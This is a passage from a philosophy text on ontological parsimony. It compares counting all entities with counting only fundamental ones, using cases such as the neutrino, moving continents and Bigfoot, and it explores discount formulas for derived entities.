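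Baker's account implies that the preference for fewer particles should sometimes weaken or disappear. Suppose physicists had already accepted two kinds of undetected particle, one with a spin of 1/2 and the other with a spin of 1/20. They would have to explain why nobody had found 1/20 of a unit of spin missing, whichever kind they thought beta decay released. Baker thinks we would have little or no preference for one particle of the first kind over ten of the second. A general rule to minimise the number of entities would still favour the single particle. If Baker is right, fewer entities are better in such cases only when they leave less to explain.

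Quantum theory excludes spins of 1/4 and 1/20, because it requires every particle's spin to be a whole-number multiple of 1/2. Nolan thinks that physicists had no reason to rule out other values at the time, but this restriction follows from the theory of angular momentum they had worked out in the mid-1920s. The ten-neutrino hypothesis is therefore useful only as a thought experiment about someone who doesn't know the restriction.

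Nolan also suggests a rival that avoids the problem. Each decay might release three particles with a spin of 1/2, two pointing one way and one the other, so that their spins add up to 1/2. Each would carry a third of the missing energy. One neutrino still seems the better hypothesis, but Baker's explanation does not apply, because neither hypothesis involves a spin smaller than 1/2. Baker cannot appeal to the energy either, because the missing amount varies continuously from one decay to the next, and he accepts that it would fit any number of particles equally well. This case is therefore better evidence than Nolan's original example for his view that the number of particles matters, even if we cannot yet say why.

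The neutrino case doesn't help to decide between the Razor and the Laser if neutrinos are fundamental, because both principles, applied to tokens, then favour one neutrino over ten. Baker calls the neutrino a new fundamental particle, and Baron and Tallant concede that it may be one. Baron and Tallant use the case because they think its reasoning applies more widely. Baker calls such cases additive, meaning that several identical things make separate contributions that add up to the observed effect. Additive cases can also involve derived things, such as Avogadro's atoms, which are Baron and Tallant's example. Baker doesn't count unseen planets as additive, because they differ in mass and their gravitational pulls can cancel out.

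### Moving continents

Baker's 2007 paper describes a dispute in biogeography, the study of where species live. In 1761 the French naturalist Buffon noticed that the Old World and the New World had almost no large mammals in common, even where their climates were similar. Others generalized this into a rule that regions on either side of a natural barrier have different species. One striking exception is Madeira, which shares 40 per cent of its native species with the North African mainland, more than 400 miles away across the sea.

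Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace explained both the rule and its exceptions by dispersal and natural selection. Species spread into new regions and evolved separately, which made the regions different. Occasionally winds, ocean currents or floating ice carried a few individuals across a barrier. If this happened recently, the two populations would still belong to the same species. Darwin and Wallace assumed that the continents and oceans had stayed roughly where they are now. In the early 1950s Léon Croizat argued that chance crossings could not account for so many shared species. He thought that land masses had moved, sunk and risen, dividing populations that had once lived together.

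Croizat also accepted dispersal and natural selection, so his theory posited everything its rival did and more. Baker considers tectonic plates the clearest new kind of entity in it, although geologists developed plate theory mainly in the 1960s. Plates and vanished land bridges consist of the same sort of matter as the rest of the Earth, so they are not new fundamental entities. They therefore add to the count under the Razor but not under the Laser. Biologists had long objected to theories of this sort. In 1876 Darwin complained to Wallace about people "sinking imaginary continents in a quite reckless manner". Baron and Tallant conclude that biologists cared about economy in derived entities.

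The biologists may have been objecting mainly to a lack of evidence. In the Malay Archipelago, neighbouring islands separated by shallow sea share more species than those separated by deep sea. Even opponents of land bridges generally accepted that one had existed there, because the shallow sea bed was independent evidence for it. Elsewhere they complained that supporters of land bridges invented land whenever they had to explain a shared species. A supporter of the Razor can say that the evidence in the Malay case outweighed the penalty for an additional entity. But a rule against inventing things to deal with each new difficulty would explain the biologists' behaviour just as well.

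The two sides did argue about whether the additional land was necessary, which is the Razor's criterion. Simpson, who defended dispersal, calculated in 1952 that if the chance of a successful crossing is one in a million each year, the chance of at least one in a million years is about 63 per cent. Critics replied that Celebes shares only 20 per cent of its species with Borneo, although Madeira is four times as far from Africa as Celebes is from Borneo. They took this as evidence that chance crossings were not the main reason remote islands share species with the mainland.

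Geologists have since established that the land masses moved, so the theory the Razor favoured was wrong about the continents. Baron and Tallant write that the Razor "gets the case right", but it matches only what many biologists said before the geological evidence came in. This is a problem for their argument because, as naturalists, they hold that philosophers should respect *successful* choices. The biologists may still have been reasonable, since evidence can favour a false theory, and one failure does not refute a principle that holds only when other things are equal. But the case cannot help show that counting derived entities leads to the truth.

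The atheistic razor led the biologists to deny, wrongly, that the continents had moved. As Baker notes, one could rescue the dispersal theory by taking no position on whether they had. Species do cross the sea by chance, and Madeira's must have done so, because the island is volcanic and was never part of Africa. The agnostic razor would therefore have done no harm here.

Biologists did not treat economy as decisive either. Many accepted land bridges even though the dispersal theory was already available. Baker concludes that scientists treat economy in entities as "more like a tie-breaker than a trump card", though only tentatively, because he relies on one case.

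### Bigfoot, telekinesis and one more squirrel

Schaffer anticipated the objection that chemists and biologists economise on derived entities. According to Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, he replied that the only economy in entities these sciences need is to make do with the fundamental entities that physics provides, and that other apparent appeals to such economy are about something else.

One of Schaffer's examples is Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature some people claim to have seen in North American forests. We reject Bigfoot because the simplest explanation of the supposed evidence is that people faked it, not because Bigfoot would add one to the number of animals. Schaffer thinks biologists have no economy-based objection to positing one more squirrel, or even one more species of roundworm. But telekinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone, seems to require a new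 fundamental force, so the Laser counts against it.

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reply that the Bigfoot example shows only that some appeals to economy are not about entities. Schaffer needs to show this for every appeal that does not concern fundamental physics, and he does not discuss Avogadro or biogeography. They also doubt that the objection to telekinesis is about economy, since the problem is that the best physics has no place for the new force, not that it would be an extra one. *Telekinesis and Quantum Field Theory* (2008), a post on Carroll's blog, likewise rejects telekinesis because the known laws of physics do not allow it.

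Schaffer could answer that believers might remove the conflict by adding a force to physics, and that this addition counts against them. They would indeed have to add one. But if physicists should already have detected a force strong enough to move a spoon, their failure to find it is a better objection than the fact that it adds to the list of forces.

Schaffer's squirrel example supports him less than it seems to. In a wood full of squirrels, one more is no surprise. But a biologist who finds a few gnawed nutshells will not infer that forty squirrels ate the nuts if one could have done it. Baker's account of the neutrino fits both judgements. Everyone already accepts that there are squirrels, so another one leaves nothing new to explain. If forty squirrels had left the small pile of shells, we would have to explain why they ate so little and left no other trace. The number of derived entities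 matters to the biologist here, but only because we would expect different evidence if there were more of them.

### Indirect costs

Schaffer writes that derived entities can count against a theory indirectly, by an amount that depends on the fundamental entities that ground them. This could explain why scientists sometimes economise on derived entities even if only fundamental ones count directly. However, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue that he has no satisfactory way to work out this amount.

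If we count the fundamental entities that actually ground whatever a theory posits, and Feng is right that strings make up Esther's particles, then Esther's theory has the same 10 fundamental types as Feng's, even though she had never heard of strings. Feng's theory then has no advantage under the Laser, and Schaffer loses his main example. Positing telekinesis would also add nothing to the count, because a power that does not exist has no grounds. If we instead count only what a theory explicitly describes as fundamental, Feng's theory regains its advantage, but there is nothing to count in a theory of genes or gas molecules that makes no claims about what is fundamental.

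Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra consider two solutions. The first is to count the entities that would have to ground the theory's posits in any possible world where those posits existed. But if nihilists are right that it is impossible for particles to compose anything, organisms could not exist or have grounds, and this method would count no fundamental entities for biology. The second, better proposal is to extend the theory in the most plausible way and count the fundamental entities in the result. A theory of genes, for example, would then include chemicals and the particles that make them up.

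This proposal seems to avoid the dilemma. Esther claims that her particles are fundamental, so no extension consistent with her theory can ground them in strings, and her theory still has 100 fundamental types to Feng's 10. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra point out that telekinesis remains a problem, because it is unclear what the most plausible extension of such an implausible theory would be. If no extension grounds telekinesis in entities that physicists recognise, the objection is again that telekinesis does not fit physics, not that it is uneconomical.

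The proposal gives interesting results for the scientific cases:

| Additional entities | Additional fundamental entities if particles are fundamental | Additional fundamental entities if only the universe is | Were the additions real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,022 more atoms in a gas molecule | Yes, if each atom needs a particle of its own | None | No |
| Nine more neutrinos in each decay | Nine | None | No |
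| Moving continents | None, since the same matter only moves | None | Yes |

If particles are fundamental, the Laser with indirect costs agrees with the Razor about atoms and neutrinos, where the Razor favoured the right theory, and is neutral about the continents, where the Razor favoured the wrong one. Three cases are too few to show that the Laser is more reliable, and the entry for atoms depends on an assumption that chemists in 1811 could not have checked. But the cases do not show that the total count is more reliable either. The table gives Schaffer little support, because on his priority monism the Laser is neutral about all three cases.

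### A principle for metaphysics only

A supporter of the Laser could avoid these cases by applying it only to theories in metaphysics. Chemists would still count atoms, while metaphysicians would leave tables out of their count. Baron and Tallant object that nobody can say exactly where metaphysics begins. For example, the hypothesis that the world is a single entangled quantum state looks like both physics and a statement of Schaffer's priority monism. But even if the boundary is vague, some questions clearly belong to metaphysics, such as whether particles compose tables.

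Their other objection is more serious. They think the best reason to trust parsimony in metaphysics is the analogy with science that Huemer considered. A supporter of the Razor can use this analogy by arguing that counting all entities has led scientists towards the truth. Anyone who restricts the Laser to metaphysics can't make the same argument for it, because a principle that doesn't apply in science can't have a record of success there. Baron and Tallant say they have no idea what could replace that argument.

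How much this argument supports the Razor depends on the Razor's own record in science. The neutrino supports both principles if it is fundamental, the extra law explains much of the preference for two atoms, and the economical theory of the continents was wrong. The comparison between science and metaphysics is also open to doubt. In *Ockham's Razors*, Sober says that trivial similarities between the two make it superficially plausible that we should judge philosophical theories by the standards appropriate to natural science. If the comparison fails, the success of science supports neither principle in metaphysics.

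The restricted Laser would still need its own argument. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra's point is that a smaller foundation leaves less unexplained. A metaphysician could use this point because it does not depend on the record of science, but it does not show that derived entities never count.

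## Whether derived entities could count for less

Philosophers who argue over the Razor and the Laser usually assume that derived entities count either fully or not at all, and Saenz's survey describes only these two policies. Schaffer suggests, as a fallback, "some discounted but still non-zero pricing policy", under which a derived entity counts against a theory, but less than a fundamental one. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, who quote this suggestion, think it is worth exploring. Baron and Tallant agree, and add that it is not what opponents of the Razor have been asking for. None of them says how large the discount should be.

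A formula makes their examples easier to compare, although it is only an aid and nobody in this debate has proposed it. If a theory has F fundamental entities and D derived ones, let

cost = F + wD,

where w is the weight of a derived entity relative to a fundamental one. The Razor sets w at 1 and the Laser sets it at 0. A negative w rewards derived entities, as Schaffer's principle of bang for the buck does, and a discount is any value between 0 and 1.

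### Fitting a weight to the published cases

Baron and Tallant illustrate the compromise with a theory that posits one fundamental object and ten derived ones, and a rival that posits two fundamental objects and four derived ones. The Razor favours the rival, which has 6 objects to the first theory's 11. If each derived object instead counts as a fraction w of a fundamental one, the first theory's total is 1 + 10w and the rival's is 2 + 4w. The first total is lower if w is below 1/6. The same calculation gives a threshold for every pair in which one theory has fewer fundamental entities and more derived ones.

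| Theories, as (F, D) | First is cheaper if w is below | Theory preferred in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Feng (10, 100), Esther (100, 0) | 0.9 | Feng's |
| (1, 10), (2, 4) | 1/6, or about 0.17 | (1, 10), to illustrate the compromise |
| (2, 100), (10, 5) | 8/95, or about 0.08 | Left open |
| (9, 1000), (10, 0) | 0.001 | (10, 0) |
| (1, one million), (2, 4) | About 0.000001 | (2, 4) |

Schaffer's judgement about Feng requires a weight below 0.9 for derived entities. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra's preference for (10, 0) requires a weight above 0.001, and any such weight also satisfies Baron and Tallant's preference for (2, 4) over a theory with a million derived objects. Any weight between 0.001 and 1/6 therefore fits all the stated preferences. It also fits the case of Charlie and Zibeon, whose theories have the same 10 fundamental types, because any positive weight favours the theory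 with fewer derived types.

The judgements are consistent, then, but the largest weight they allow is more than 160 times the smallest. Weights of 0.1 and 0.01 both fit, yet they rank the pair that Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra leave open in opposite orders. At 0.1 the theory with (2, 100) has a weighted total of 12 and its rival 10.5, while at 0.01 the totals are 3 and 10.05.

Baron and Tallant ask how many derived objects the theory with one fundamental object could have before we should prefer (2, 4). They consider a hundred, a thousand and a million, and are confident only about the million. The answer depends only on w, the weight of a derived object relative to a fundamental one, so being unsure of the number is the same as being unsure of w. The number is 4 + 1/w, which is 14 if w is 0.1, 104 if it is 0.01 and 1,004 if it is 0.001.

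The lower limit of the range is also open to doubt. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra's probabilistic argument favours (9, 1000) if the grounding claims add no risk. Someone who trusts that argument more than the intuition needs a weight below 0.001. Any such weight above one in a million still gives the same verdict as Baron and Tallant on the million derived objects.

The scientific cases can help show whether w, the weight given to derived entities, is above zero, but not how large it is. Baron and Tallant ask whether a revised principle would give the right results for Avogadro's molecules and the distribution of species. If the rival hypotheses in each case have the same fundamental entities, any positive weight favours molecules of two atoms over molecules of 1,024, and the theory without moving continents over its rival.

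### How quickly a discount runs out

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra warn that if derived entities count for only slightly less than fundamental ones, the resulting principle may be closer to the Razor than to the Laser. This can happen even if derived entities count for much less, because they may vastly outnumber the fundamental ones.

Suppose that on one theory every combination of two or more particles forms a whole, while a rival theory has one more particle but no wholes. If each particle counts as 1 and each whole as 0.01, then with six particles the first theory has 57 wholes and a total of 6.57, against 7 for its rival. With seven particles it has 120 wholes and a total of 8.2, against 8, so the wholes now count for more than the extra particle. If each whole counted as one millionth, this would first happen at 20 particles.

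Priority monism, which has a single fundamental object, delays the result only slightly. A monist universe of 25 particles and all their combinations has 33,554,430 derived objects, which count for about 33.6 at a weight of one in a million. Adding the universe brings the total to about 34.6, which is more than the total of 25 for 25 fundamental particles that compose nothing. For someone who accepts as many wholes as Schaffer does, a fixed discount has nearly the same effect as the Razor in any world of realistic size.

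His arguments for the Laser do not support a discount either, as Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra point out. They reject those arguments altogether, but even someone who accepts them cannot use them to justify a discount. The case of Esther and Feng fits every weight below 0.9, so it cannot show that derived entities should count for a hundredth rather than a half. The analogy with defined concepts, if it works, supports a weight of exactly zero.

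### Derived entities as a tie-breaker

Baron and Tallant consider a version that seems not to need a weight for derived entities. On this version, the theory with fewer fundamental entities is more parsimonious, however many derived entities it has. If two theories have equally many fundamental entities, the one with fewer derived entities is more parsimonious. This resembles alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

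It is a separate question whether parsimony itself is only a tie-breaker among theoretical virtues. In *Space, Time and Parsimony*, Nolan thinks it carries more weight than that. He would sometimes keep a simple theory and treat an awkward piece of evidence as an anomaly rather than greatly complicate the theory to fit it. He could still use derived entities only to break ties when measuring a theory's parsimony.

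The tie-breaker version favours Zibeon's theory over Charlie's, and Feng's theory over the one to which Dave adds 200 idle particles. It also fits Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra's view that a theory is sometimes more believable because it has fewer fundamental entities, and sometimes because it has no superfluous derived ones. But it conflicts with their intuition by favouring nine fundamental entities with 1,000 derived ones over ten with none. It also conflicts with Baron and Tallant's intuition by favouring one fundamental object with a million derived ones, or even a trillion, over two with four.

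Baron and Tallant object to the tie-breaker version on grounds of probability. It favours a theory with two fundamental entities and ten derived ones over a theory with five fundamental entities and two derived ones. They argue that the second theory is more probable if fundamental entities and some derived ones are adjustable parameters, and each additional parameter of either sort lowers a theory's probability by the same amount. To avoid this conclusion, a supporter of the tie-breaker would have to say that fundamental entities lower a theory's probability much more than derived ones do, and Baron and Tallant see no justification for saying so.

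In Baron and Tallant's example, the second theory has fewer parameters only if the first has at least four more adjustable derived entities than the second, a condition they do not state. If only three of the first theory's ten derived entities are adjustable, for instance, it has five parameters, and the second theory has at least five. Baron and Tallant also assume that a derived parameter matters as much as a fundamental one, which anyone who thinks derived entities count for less will deny. Under the formula, the first theory (2, 10) is simpler than the second (5, 2) whenever w is below 3/8.

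A stronger objection does not depend on those numbers. If each derived entity lowers a theory's probability by the same factor, however close to 1, then enough of them will outweigh a fundamental entity. The tie-breaker can reflect probability only if the derived entities have a limited effect in total. One formula with this property is

cost = F + D/(D + 1).

The second term is 0 when there are no derived entities, 1/2 when there is one and 10/11 when there are ten. It keeps rising but never reaches 1, so it can break ties but never outweigh a difference of one fundamental entity.

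There is some reason for a limit of this sort. If all the derived entities follow from a single bridging principle, accepting them is no riskier than accepting the principle. But the principle might be much less probable than a typical fundamental entity, and accepting it could then be riskier than accepting one or even several extra fundamental entities. The tie-breaker version gives the right ranking only if bridging principles are always fairly likely to be true.

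### Several levels of derivation

The formula groups all derived entities together, although some exist in virtue of others. Particles may make up molecules, which make up cells, which make up a cat. Baron and Tallant ask whether these levels matter. If two theories have the same fundamental entities, but one adds 2*n* things at the next level up and the other adds 8*n* things at the level above that, it is not obvious which addition counts for more.

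One could apply the discount again at each level, so that an entity one step from the foundation has a weight of w and an entity two steps away has a weight of w². The first theory's additions then count for 2*n*w and the second's for 8*n*w². The larger group counts for less if w is below 1/4.

Repeating the discount can also reverse the verdict about the case that Baron and Tallant used against bang for the buck. In that case, one fundamental entity grounds either four others, which each ground one more, or two others, which each ground four more.

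| Method | Theory with 9 entities | Theory with 11 entities | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount for all derived entities | 1 + 8w | 1 + 10w | The theory with 9, for any positive w |
| Discount repeated at each level | 1 + 4w + 4w² | 1 + 2w + 8w² | The theory with 11, if w is between 0 and 1/2 |

A repeated discount captures the advantage that Baron and Tallant saw in having fewer intermediate entities. But it would have an odd consequence if physicists discovered a new level below the particles. Everything above the particles, including cats, would then be one step further from the foundation and count for less, even if biologists had learned nothing new about cats.

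It is also unclear how to assign levels. For example, the set of an electron and a table has one member that may be fundamental and another that is several steps up. There may also be no lowest level. Nolan describes the possibility that every region of spacetime divides into smaller regions without end. If the smaller regions always ground the larger ones, no region is fundamental. Under the Laser, the whole of spacetime then does not count against a theory, and a discount that grows with each step up from the lowest level cannot be calculated.

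### Infinite numbers of entities

Infinite totals are a bigger problem for a discount than for the Laser. Anyone who believes in infinitely many numbers has an infinite total, whatever else they posit. This is a problem for every method that counts tokens if numbers are fundamental, but if they are derived, the Laser avoids it because it ignores D. A discount with any positive weight makes wD infinite, so a theory with one fundamental particle and a theory with a thousand have the same infinite total. The tie-breaker version can still rank these two theories, but not two theories that have the same number of fundamental entities and infinitely many derived ones each.

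Nolan's remedy of counting each kind separately gives a list of counts instead of a single score. If one theory posits more planets and another posits more comets, someone has to decide how to weigh planets against comets, as well as derived entities against fundamental ones. Nolan also says he knows of no appealing general test for when something belongs to a new kind.

Another remedy is to ignore the entities both theories share and compare only the rest. This removes the numbers if both theories include them, but it doesn't help when the disagreement is about something infinite. Suppose that one theory divides a region of space into finitely many smallest parts and another divides it into infinitely many points, and that in both theories the region is fundamental and the parts or points derive from it. The theories are then equally simple by the Laser. But if each derived entity counts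 for even a trillionth as much as a fundamental one, the theory with points is infinitely less simple, and no finite advantage in explanation could make up for that.

According to Nolan, Roy Sorensen has argued that philosophers and cosmologists have been quite willing to posit endless time and boundless space, which seems to conflict with a preference for parsimony. Nolan replies that parsimony may be a fairly weak consideration and that these theorists may have had strong reasons on the other side. This reply is reasonable, but someone who gives every derived entity the same positive weight cannot use it, because infinitely many derived entities would then carry an infinite penalty. A penalty with an upper limit, such as D/(D + 1), would avoid this problem, but it would treat all infinite totals alike.

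### Where a weight could come from

Without an independent reason to give derived entities a particular weight, anyone can choose the weight that favours their own theory. Nolan left the weight of parsimony open in his first paper on economy in tokens, and in his later one he adds that the strength of a theoretical consideration may not have quite the same structure as weight. If so, there may be no precise answer to whether a table counts for a tenth or a hundredth of a particle.

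A supporter of the Razor can explain why derived entities would seem to count for less even if they count fully. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra hold that a theory with fewer fundamental entities has the further merit of leaving less unexplained, and the apparent discount could come from this second merit. Suppose a theory receives a penalty of 1 for each entity it posits, and a further penalty of *u* for each fundamental entity because it is unexplained. The total penalty is (1 + *u*)F + D, which ranks theories as the original formula does when *w* is 1/(1 + *u*). On this measure, (1, 10) is preferable to (2, 4) only if *u* is above 5. But it is no clearer how large *u* should be than how large *w* should be.

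Probability gives a more definite answer. If each fundamental entity has a probability of *p*, each derived entity has a probability of *q* given its grounds, and all these claims are independent, then the probability of the theory is *p* to the power of F times *q* to the power of D. Taking logarithms turns this into the formula above, with

w = log *q* / log *p*.

If *p* is 0.9, a derived entity with a *q* of 0.999 has a weight of just under 0.01, and one that is certain to exist given its grounds has a weight of zero. But if *q* is 0.5, the weight is about 6.6, so the derived entity counts for more than six fundamental ones. The set of two particles would have a very different weight from one of Dave's idle particles, although both are derived. Where one bridging principle covers many entities, the claims about them are not independent, so the entities have no separate weights.
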